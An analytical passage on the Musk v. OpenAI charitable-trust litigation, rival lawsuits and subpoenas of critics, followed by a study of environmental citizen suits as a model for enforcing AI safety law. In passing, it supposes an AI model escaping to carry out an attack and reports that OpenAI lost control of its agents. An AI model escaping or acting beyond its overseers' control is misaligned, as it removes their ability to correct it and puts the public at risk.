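Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space. He resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August. xAI joined as a plaintiff in November.

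The complaint combined a donor's case with a competitor's. As a donor, Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, which is created when someone hands over property and shows that they intend it for a charitable purpose. He said the terms of his gifts were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. In his account, OpenAI broke both terms when it moved its staff and intellectual property into a commercial company and took $13 billion from Microsoft. The complaint also contained nine claims about antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case in April 2025 so that the donor's claims would go to trial first.

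According to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026), Musk amended the remedies he wanted in April 2026, as the trial approached, to include Altman's resignation and a restructuring of OpenAI, and the defendants complained that this disrupted their preparation. He also wanted hundreds of billions of dollars from OpenAI, its executives and Microsoft, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) puts the figure at $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had given OpenAI.

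### March 2025: no injunction

In late 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest.

In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk had no written contract, but he had emails in which the founders discussed their altruistic aims. She found these "highly suggestive", though there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

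However, she took the possible harm to the public seriously. Local News Matters reports that she agreed there is "significant and irreparable harm" when a nonprofit uses the public's money to convert into a for-profit. She offered to try that claim in autumn 2025, although she expected the whole case to take until 2027 or 2028.

In her preliminary injunction ruling, Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing for the time being, in a footnote, but doubted whether the emails had created a trust. An attorney general relying on the same emails would have faced the same doubt. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a blog post by a non-lawyer who quotes the ruling at length, argues convincingly against some commentators' conclusion that Musk had a good case and lacked only standing, so that an attorney general could have won it. But an attorney general could also have relied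 on the purpose in OpenAI's founding documents, which binds a charity whatever it told a particular donor.

### January 2026: Musk has standing

OpenAI then asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the donor's claims without a trial. She refused, ruling that Musk could sue both as the settlor of the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in it. He had kept a right to advise on the use of his money, and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

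Her ruling on intermediaries may matter more to other donors. OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing because he had not made the cash donations himself. His first gifts went through YC.org, a charity that accepted money for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money. The donor can then advise the fund's sponsor on which charities to support, and the sponsor usually follows that advice but does not have to.

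OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court would not let a donor sue his fund's sponsor over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers saw three differences. Musk was suing the charity that received the money over the terms of the gift, and he had used his right to advise when he directed the money to OpenAI. He also said that he had attached conditions to his gifts, whereas the donor in *Pinkert* had attached none. She wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that ruling otherwise would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

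OpenAI also argued that Musk had made an outright gift for its general purposes, which creates no trust. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donor can attach a condition that matches what the charity already does. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital already does such research. On that reasoning, a large donor might make a mission commitment enforceable by repeating it as a condition of the gift. She left the question of whether Musk had done so for trial.

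The ruling is of limited help to future plaintiffs. It came from a federal trial judge, whose view of California trust law does not bind the state's courts, and at that stage she had to read the disputed evidence in Musk's favour.

### May 2026: too late

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge had to make the decision herself. She dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

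The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). That period generally starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so his claim was probably too late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before August 2021.

There was plenty of evidence that he did. In 2017 Musk began to suspect that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of OpenAI's for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not respond to either, but that month he asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

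Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. Altman had said that investors in the for-profit arm should never expect a profit. There was no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the cap on their profits or about the nonprofit's transfer of almost all its intellectual property. Musk said he understood the extent of the change only when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, a deal OpenAI announced in January 2023.

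After the verdict, Musk complained that he lost on "a calendar technicality". He is right that nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. His lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same point in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* and added that the evidence of a breach was strong.

The time limit for suing matters when rivals act as enforcers because it penalises plaintiffs who hold a grievance until it is most useful, whatever their motive. Musk objected publicly in 2020 but sued in 2024, after he had founded a competitor and OpenAI had become one of the world's most valuable private companies. However, the time limit also meant that a possible breach of a promise to the public went unexamined because of what one donor knew. The jury's finding was about Musk's knowledge, so it would not by itself stop an attorney general from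 making the same accusation.

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party usually can't appeal until the trial judge has entered a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on part of the case. The competition claims were still open. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a senior judge from Alabama to mediate those claims, any counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment. An appeals court could still revive the charitable trust claim or reject her ruling on standing.

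### The evidence of rivalry

Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI in two other cases.

| Case | Main accusation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, donor's claims (August 2024) | Breach of charitable trust | Dismissed in May 2026; Musk announced an appeal |
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, competition claims | Antitrust violations, unfair competition, false advertising | In mediation from July 2026 |
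| X Corp and xAI against Apple and OpenAI (August 2025) | Conspiracy to monopolise smartphones and chatbots | Resolved with Apple in September 2026; continuing against OpenAI |
| xAI against OpenAI (September 2025) | Theft of trade secrets | Dismissed in June 2026; xAI appealed in July |

The trade secret case was weak. Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She had already let xAI rewrite its complaint once, and this time she dismissed the case without allowing another rewrite (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

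The other antitrust case has lasted longer. It concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices, which Musk's companies call an unlawful conspiracy (Reuters, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). The companies resolved their claims against Apple but kept suing OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the Texas court ruled that it was irrelevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Three federal cases against one competitor within fourteen months look like a campaign. They do not show that every case was baseless, because close competitors also have more real disputes with each other.

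Musk's side gave more direct evidence in the charity case itself. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* reports that at a hearing in February 2025 his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, argued that xAI would lose access to a small pool of wealthy investors without an injunction. That is an injury to a competitor, unrelated to the terms of a gift. OpenAI said the order would "debilitate" its business to the advantage of Musk's own company, and Gonzalez Rogers called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires", according to Fortune (2025).

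Six days after that hearing, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer. Musk was asking a court to keep OpenAI a charity while offering to buy it, which is hard to explain if he cared only about the mission. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its conversion, so he may have meant it partly to raise the price OpenAI's investors would have to pay the charity.

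OpenAI called the bid a sham. In April 2025 it filed counterclaims accusing Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships, and in August Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them. The counterclaims belong to the second phase of the case, so no court has yet decided whether the bid was genuine. OpenAI also raised a defence of "unclean hands", which lets a court deny some remedies to a plaintiff who has acted wrongly in the same matter. It argued that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival business. The jury did not reach this defence, because it found that Musk's claims came too late.

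The value to xAI of burdening OpenAI, d in the earlier formula, could have been large. OpenAI had to complete its restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Musk's suit had a 1% chance of making OpenAI lose that investment, and xAI would have gained one dollar for every ten that OpenAI lost. The suit would then have been worth $40 million to xAI on average, more than Musk's original gifts, whatever a court decided about the mission.

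Musk's ownership of a competitor, his bid for OpenAI and his request to remove its chief executive are documented. These facts make it reasonable to infer that he sued mainly to hurt OpenAI, but they don't prove it. If he meant to deprive OpenAI of money, he failed. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and was worth about $852 billion by the time of the trial.

### The attorney general's refusal

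Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for him, had also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as relators. The office refused on April 14, 2025 (OpenAI, *Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025).

Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, said the request did not serve the public interest of Californians. A relator generally has no personal stake, she wrote, but it appeared that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). Musk's lawyer answered that she had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He asked the office to reconsider, but in June it told him that the law gave him no right to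 reconsideration (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

Musk had named the attorney general as a defendant in his own suit, and the office asked to be dismissed without taking a position on OpenAI's conduct. It had good reason to keep its distance, because it was reviewing the restructuring and Musk, with a $97.4 billion offer pending, would have been an awkward relator. But an official's refusal can keep a competitor out of court only if the competitor has no other way to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers recognised that Musk had his own right to sue as a donor.

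Competitors can also press officials without suing. In December 2024 Meta, which develops its own models, wrote to Attorney General Rob Bonta urging him to stop OpenAI's conversion, according to The Markup (2025). Meta warned that startups might otherwise get a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began to make money. OpenAI did not have to pay for discovery because of the letter, and the decision stayed with Bonta, who could judge Meta's argument without trusting its motives.

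### What the public learned

Discovery produced evidence that no charity or journalist could have demanded. The most revealing documents were private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that September. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that they could not honestly claim to be, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" is a common name for a company with a public purpose.) He also wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

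Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. They are also private thoughts written during a struggle for control, and they mostly concern what the writer owed Musk rather than what OpenAI owed the public. Musk's own position in 2017 was not purely about the mission either. He proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and trial evidence showed a dispute over whether he would have sole control of any for-profit arm.

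Other evidence bears more directly on the mission. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". An OpenAI representative testified that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, into the for-profit arm. A 2022 planning document listed removing the nonprofit from formal control as a goal. At the trial, Musk's lawyers also presented evidence that Brockman's stake in the company was worth $30 billion, and that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had since made large deals with OpenAI.

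Outsiders used the dispute in their own letters to Bonta. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* announced a letter in which the group cited allegations from a Musk complaint and urged Bonta to investigate. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to him about Cerebras a week after the verdict, and the timing suggests that the trial raised the subject or at least revived it. Neither letter proves that Bonta learned anything new, since he may already have obtained much of this evidence through his own subpoenas.

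The public learned little about safety from the trial. The two sides accused each other of not caring about it, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept out evidence and long arguments on the subject, and she would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She told the lawyers that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony", because Musk warned of the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit AI company. She said the trial was about a breach of charitable trust, and a trial about harm to humanity would have to come another day. She was probably right as a matter of law, but as a result the largest private suit over a developer's mission left open how a court would handle a broken safety commitment.

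### Did the suit change the restructuring?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. On May 5, 2025, it dropped that part of the plan. OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It did not credit Musk, but a defendant would be unlikely to credit the person suing it.

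Two events in those five months suggest that the suit may have played a role. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March that the claim deserved an early trial, and Musk's $97.4 billion offer in February set a public price for the nonprofit's control. A board that gave up control for much less would have had to explain why. In October the nonprofit ended up with a stake worth about $130 billion, although the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation alone could account for that.

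*What the headlines miss about the latest decision* argued that the March ruling might invite the attorneys general to intervene. But The Markup was reporting on a California investigation in January, and Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief with Gonzalez Rogers before she ruled. The ruling therefore did not start the officials' reviews, though it may have strengthened their position by showing that a court took the claim seriously. Labour groups, charities and former employees were also pressing the same officials that spring, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one influence.

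The discovery evidence is easier to rule out as a public influence, because Brockman's notes became widely known in January 2026, more than two months after the officials had approved the restructuring. The notes could have affected the terms only if officials saw them privately. Musk did not think the retreat in May was enough, since he filed a new complaint 17 days later.

The suit therefore probably added some pressure to a negotiation already under way. No public document shows that Bonta or Delaware's Kathy Jennings obtained a particular condition because of the suit.

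### The cost to other critics

Musk's case gave other people a chance to be heard. Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy, filed a brief in support of an injunction, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed their own brief. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had cited that control when recruiting people like them. None of them had standing to bring the claim, so without Musk's suit they could not have made these arguments in court.

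The suit also gave OpenAI a reason to investigate its critics. During 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, to find out whether Musk was funding or directing them. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena. By his account, OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating at the time. Calvin said that Encode was not funded by Musk and had refused to hand over the documents, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of the bill.

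The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, denied receiving any funding from Musk and said that OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He later said that insurers had declined to cover the group because of the dispute. Being unable to get insurance could be a greater burden than the legal work for an organisation with a handful of staff.

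OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to file a brief in Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind an organisation that took an opponent's side. Subpoenas of this kind are common in litigation, but Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon had a point about funding, since a competitor can hide behind a charity, and a court can prevent this only if it can find out who is paying. One recipient of OpenAI's demands, the Future of Life Institute, had taken money from Musk years earlier. But OpenAI did not need a charity's messages with legislators about a pending bill to find out whether Musk had funded it. OpenAI has not publicly shown that Musk funded Encode or The Midas Project. The recipients have documented how broad the demands were, but it is an inference that OpenAI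 intended to silence them.

These problems arose partly because the plaintiff was a rival. If a charity with no commercial ties had brought the same claim, OpenAI would have had much less reason to ask whether its other critics were working for a competitor. Musk paid his own lawyers, but his suit also brought suspicion on people who agreed with him.

### Two readings of Musk's suit

Musk's defenders can argue that a rival was the only outsider with the money and the standing to sue. None of the directors who removed Altman in 2023 went to court. The attorneys general negotiated in private and approved the restructuring. Encode and the former employees could only file briefs. Musk had made a large gift, arguably with conditions, and could afford nearly two years of motions and a three-week trial. His claim was serious enough that Gonzalez Rogers called it a toss-up and then sent it to trial.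 He also forced the disclosure of documents that bear on whether a charity's leaders had deceived a donor. On this view his motives don't matter much, because a judge could have ordered OpenAI to honour its purpose even if he sued to help his own AI company.

Musk was not the only donor who could have afforded to sue. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, committed $30 million to OpenAI, almost as much as Musk gave. But it described the grant as general support, which a donor cannot enforce under the newer restatement. Moskovitz also later invested in Anthropic, so even the obvious alternative to Musk had a stake in a rival. People who know enough about frontier AI to fund it early often end up owning part of several developers.

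OpenAI's defenders can argue that Musk used a charity's purpose to attack a competitor. He knew of the for-profit arm in 2018, complained about Microsoft in 2020 and sued only when he had a competing product to sell. He then tried to buy the charity whose independence he was defending, and asked a judge to remove its chief executive and dismantle its business. His lawyer told the court that the injunction he sought would protect xAI's access to investors. The case produced no court order protecting OpenAI's mission, and small charities that had nothing to do with xAI had to answer subpoenas. If Musk had sued in 2019, when he was a former director with no AI company of his own, he would have been within the time limit and it would have been much harder to call him a competitor.

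## What have environmental citizen suits achieved?

*Musk v. OpenAI* was one case with a very unusual plaintiff. Environmental law offers a much longer record of what happens when a legislature lets outsiders enforce public duties. Congress authorized citizen suits in the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, and most federal pollution laws now allow them.

Musk's AI company, xAI, has faced the threat of such a suit. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, notified xAI that it would sue over dozens of gas turbines that allegedly had no permit at a data centre in Memphis. Local officials issued a permit soon afterwards, and xAI removed the turbines that the permit did not cover, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds* (2026). xAI had already applied for the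 permit, so the notice may not have caused either event. Still, the NAACP was able to threaten a suit over the turbines' exhaust, whereas no outsider could seek the SB 53 penalty if xAI broke the safety framework for its AI models.

### How a Clean Water Act suit works

Senator Philip Hart of Michigan wanted citizen suits because of pollution in Lake Superior. According to *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner 2025), Hart said that federal officials already had the legal power to stop the pollution, but the people who cared most about the lake did not, and had to "watch despairingly" while officials delayed.

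A metal-plating plant that pipes wastewater into a river needs a permit. Suppose the permit limits it to 10 kilograms of zinc a day. The plant must test its wastewater and file the results in public discharge monitoring reports. One summer, the reports show 14 kilograms a day on 30 days. According to *Citizen suit enforcement*, courts came to treat these reports as prima facie evidence, which proves the violation unless the company can rebut it. A local river group that sues therefore needs no inspectors and little discovery. It also does not have to show that the plant was careless or that any fish died. The plant has a reason to report honestly, because knowingly filing false figures is a crime.

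Under section 505 of the act, the group must then notify the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and wait 60 days. During that time, the company can fix the problem or the government can take over enforcement. If officials file their own case in court and are "diligently prosecuting" it, the group cannot bring a separate one, although it can join theirs in federal court. This gives officials the first chance to sue and spares the company two cases over the same violation. The diligence requirement is meant to stop a friendly agency from protecting a company by filing a case it does not intend to pursue.

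If nobody takes over, the group can sue. The court can order the plant to comply and impose a civil penalty. The maximum is more than $60,000 a day for each violation, so a violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of more than $1.8 million. Because the act sets penalties by the day, it avoids the uncertainty over how to count violations of SB 53.

The penalty goes to the United States Treasury. Some supporters of the act wanted plaintiffs to share in the fines, but Congress refused. May's *Now More Than Ever* (2011) describes the result as a private enforcement suit "without the bounty". In the earlier formula, p·g + d > c, the group's private gain g is zero, which is the arrangement Landes and Posner's argument supports.

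Congress reduced c instead. A court may award whichever side wins its reasonable costs for lawyers and experts, but courts usually make a plaintiff pay only if the suit was frivolous, so in practice the act has one-way fee shifting. If the two sides settle through a consent judgment, a deal that the court turns into an order, the judge can't approve it until 45 days after the attorney general and the EPA receive a copy (text in PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365*). This gives officials time to object to a deal that pays the group well but leaves the river polluted.

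### The limits that courts have set

The Supreme Court limited these suits in 1987, in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*. Gwaltney of Smithfield, a Virginia meat company, had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits, and two environmental groups sued a month after its last reported violation. The Court pointed out that the act covers anyone "alleged to be in violation", in the present tense, so a group must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. A company can therefore often avoid a suit by complying before the 60-day notice period ends, which still serves the goal of cleaner water.

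The same rule would have odd effects on safety commitments. If a developer published a transparency report two days late, the violation would be over before anyone could sue. A developer that released a model without a promised cyberattack test might be in breach for as long as the untested model stays on the market, or it might have breached only once, on the day of release. A legislature can settle the question in the statute, as Congress did in 1990 when it let citizens sue over repeated past violations of the Clean Air Act.

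The Constitution also limits who can sue in federal court, and Congress cannot change that limit. A plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group sued because federal agencies were funding projects abroad without checking the effect on endangered species. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to return. The Court held that "some day" intentions were not enough to let them sue, even though the law allowed suits by any person. Justice Kennedy acknowledged that asking whether the women had bought airline tickets might seem trivial, but agreed that they needed definite plans.

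Six years later, the Court heard a case about a duty much like those in SB 53. The Steel Company, a Chicago manufacturer, had failed for years to file the annual reports on toxic chemicals that federal law required. It filed them only after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Court held that the group could not sue, because the company had no continuing violation to correct and any penalties would go to the Treasury. An outsider whose threat to sue gets a late report published may therefore lose the right to go to court.

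*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) made suits easier again. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its limit for discharging mercury into a river 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but local people testified that they had stopped fishing, swimming and picnicking there because they worried about the discharges. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, because plaintiffs must show injury to themselves, not to the environment. It also held that a penalty paid to the Treasury can help a plaintiff by deterring violations that would otherwise continue. Barnett and Terrell (2001), economists critical of citizen suits, called the decision key to the future of such suits.

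In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court became stricter about lawsuits based on risk. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label during the period in question. The Court explained that a person at risk of future harm may ask for an injunction if the harm is imminent and substantial enough, but the risk alone does not entitle them to damages.

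### Can a risk count as an injury?

The safety charity in the opening example would want a court to order the missing test, so *TransUnion* does not rule out its case. But it would struggle to show that the harm is imminent. Its claim depends on four things: the model has the skill to carry out an attack, someone misuses it or it escapes, the attack reaches one of the charity's members, and the test would have prevented it. If each had a one in four chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 0.4%. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a claim that depended on a similar chain of possibilities, and held that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money on precautions.

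A 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion is worth $4 million to avoid. But when courts apply the injury test, they mostly consider the probability of harm without multiplying it by the size of the harm, so the test suits frequent small harms better than rare catastrophes.

Judges have sometimes allowed lawsuits over very small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule that allowed continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The extra risk of skin cancer was about one in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly 500,000 members, so the judges could infer that two to four of them would develop cancer as a result. A charity could not easily make that argument about AI, because nobody has a reliable rate for AI catastrophes and a single disaster might injure every member or none.

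The rival developer would have less trouble establishing standing. It paid for the equivalent test and lost customers while it waited. That is a concrete financial loss caused by competition, and a court order could reduce it. The constitutional test therefore tends to favor the plaintiff with the most suspect motive over the one with the least to gain.

State courts do not have to apply the federal standing test, so California could let a charity enforce SB 53 in state court without showing an injury. California already gives outsiders broad access to court under its environmental review law, which businesses have also used against competitors.

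### How many suits are there, and who brings them?

*Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) has the broadest data on these suits. It uses Justice Department records of 5,612 environmental cases from 2001 to 2016, plus court documents from the Westlaw legal database to fill gaps. Most of the suits challenged the federal government, often over a new regulation. Only 18% were the kind discussed here, in which a plaintiff tries to enforce the law against a polluter. Plaintiffs filed about 80 of those a year under the three main pollution laws, while federal officials issued about 2,500 enforcement orders a year.

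Gardner's figures are higher. He matched 2,907 notices sent under the Clean Water Act over ten years with federal court records and found that 1,108 became lawsuits. That is about 290 notices and 110 suits a year under that law alone, which suggests that the Justice Department's records miss some cases. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun report an earlier count by May of about 650 notices and 70 suits a year under several laws between 1995 and early 2002. By any of these counts, letting almost anyone affected by pollution sue has not led to a very large number of lawsuits.

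A few groups bring many of the cases. More than a third of the notices in Gardner's data came from organisations that sent at least 50 each. In Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's sample of suits against polluters, 40% came from California and Washington State, and a single fishing group filed 40% of the California cases. Texas has about five times as many permitted facilities as Washington but far fewer suits.

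Congress expected citizens to step in where officials were lax. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun tested this with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors. States had more suits if they had more environmental groups or were in the Ninth Circuit, whose judges environmental plaintiffs tend to prefer. How strictly officials enforced the law made no detectable difference to the number of suits. *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) likewise found little evidence that suits under two other environmental laws make up for lax administrations.

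Gardner found some exceptions. In states with many environmental groups, notices were more common where the EPA had identified fewer violations, so the groups filled some gaps at that stage. But a notice costs little to send, and experienced groups were much more likely to follow up with a lawsuit where the EPA had already imposed large penalties, perhaps because they could use its evidence. AI safety groups would probably depend on officials in the same way, since most of OpenAI's losses of control over its agents came to light only through California's investigation.

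Plaintiffs won or settled about half the suits Gardner tracked. People and groups that had sent only one notice succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for the most experienced groups, which did especially badly before conservative courts. He thinks the large groups lose more often because they use lawsuits to test new legal arguments. A 2017 study by the lawyer Mark Ryan, summarised by Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, found that nearly all of 567 Clean Water Act suits ended in consent decrees. Ryan's result is hard to reconcile with Gardner's, and the difference may come from the records each used.

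Winning a suit does not necessarily reduce pollution, and neither Gardner nor Adelman and Reilly-Diakun measured whether it did. *Citizen Suits* quotes a Senate committee's 1985 claim that the suits had "deterred violators and resulted in significant compliance gains", but the committee supported the suits and was judging them early. A better test would use plants' own reports to compare later discharges from plants that groups sued with those from similar plants they did not sue.

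### Do private suits replace public enforcement?

Regulators might enforce less if citizens sue. This is hard to test by comparing places with many suits and places with few, because the dirtiest plants are likely to attract both lawsuits and inspectors. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) tried to get around this with judicial instruments, which are characteristics of the courts that make private suits more or less likely but should not otherwise affect what regulators do. According to Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, the study covered 54 Clean Water Act cases against public sewage works.

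They found that private suits led to more public monitoring but significantly fewer public penalties. This fits the model in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), in which a regulator relies more on citizens when it expects them to win larger penalties. It also resembles McAfee and colleagues' conclusion that governments will leave antitrust cases to rivals who can sue cheaply.

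Fewer public penalties can leave the public better or worse off. The public gains if a river group obtains a $500,000 penalty and the agency spends its time inspecting another plant instead, but loses if the group settles for a small payment and the agency then does nothing. The study cannot show which happened more often, and 54 cases against public bodies are weak evidence about private companies. But it suggests that California's attorney general might investigate AI developers more and penalise them less if charities could also sue.

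Since 2025 the opposite case has arisen in the United States, where officials have withdrawn first. The Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters on referral from the EPA in the year after January 20, 2025, 76% fewer than in the Biden administration's first year, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group. Lawyers for companies told Bloomberg Tax they were seeing more citizen suits, and one firm's clients received four notices in three weeks. But most of the cases are too new to count, and the groups that bring them have small budgets. "We have to pick our spots," said Howard Learner, who runs an environmental law centre in Chicago. Citizens also cannot bring criminal charges, which prosecutors tend to reserve for the worst violations.

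The EPA has become more hostile to private suits. In a recent memorandum it promised to act swiftly against third parties who use "abusive litigation tactics", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes “Prior Notice” Rule to Require Electronic Submission of Citizen Suit* (2026). It has also proposed requiring electronic notices so that mail delivery no longer uses up part of the 60-day notice period. However, the agency can generally block a suit only by getting the Justice Department to file its own enforcement case in court, and that department's environmental enforcement section has shrunk by nearly two-thirds, to about 50 lawyers.

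Private suits can also change what officials work on. The Endangered Species Act gives the government fixed deadlines for deciding whether to protect a species, and missing one is easy to prove. Groups filed 141 suits over such deadlines between 2005 and 2015 and prevailed in about three-quarters of them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the wildlife agency had delayed other legal duties to comply. Many people fear that letting outsiders sue will shift priorities in this way. However, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also describe an earlier study by Eric Biber and Berry Brosi, which found that the species in the lawsuits were consistently more threatened than those that were not. The suits apparently redirected part of the agency's work without making its priorities worse.

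### Fees and captured agencies

Michael Greve made the best-known case against citizen suits in a 1990 article, *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law*. In Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's summary, he argued that legal fees make enforcement attractive to almost no one but environmental groups, that these groups had formed an "enforcement cartel", and that they nearly always sued private industry instead of the government. He had little systematic data at the time. Plaintiffs could not keep the penalties, but they could settle for a payment to an environmental project, sometimes one they ran themselves.

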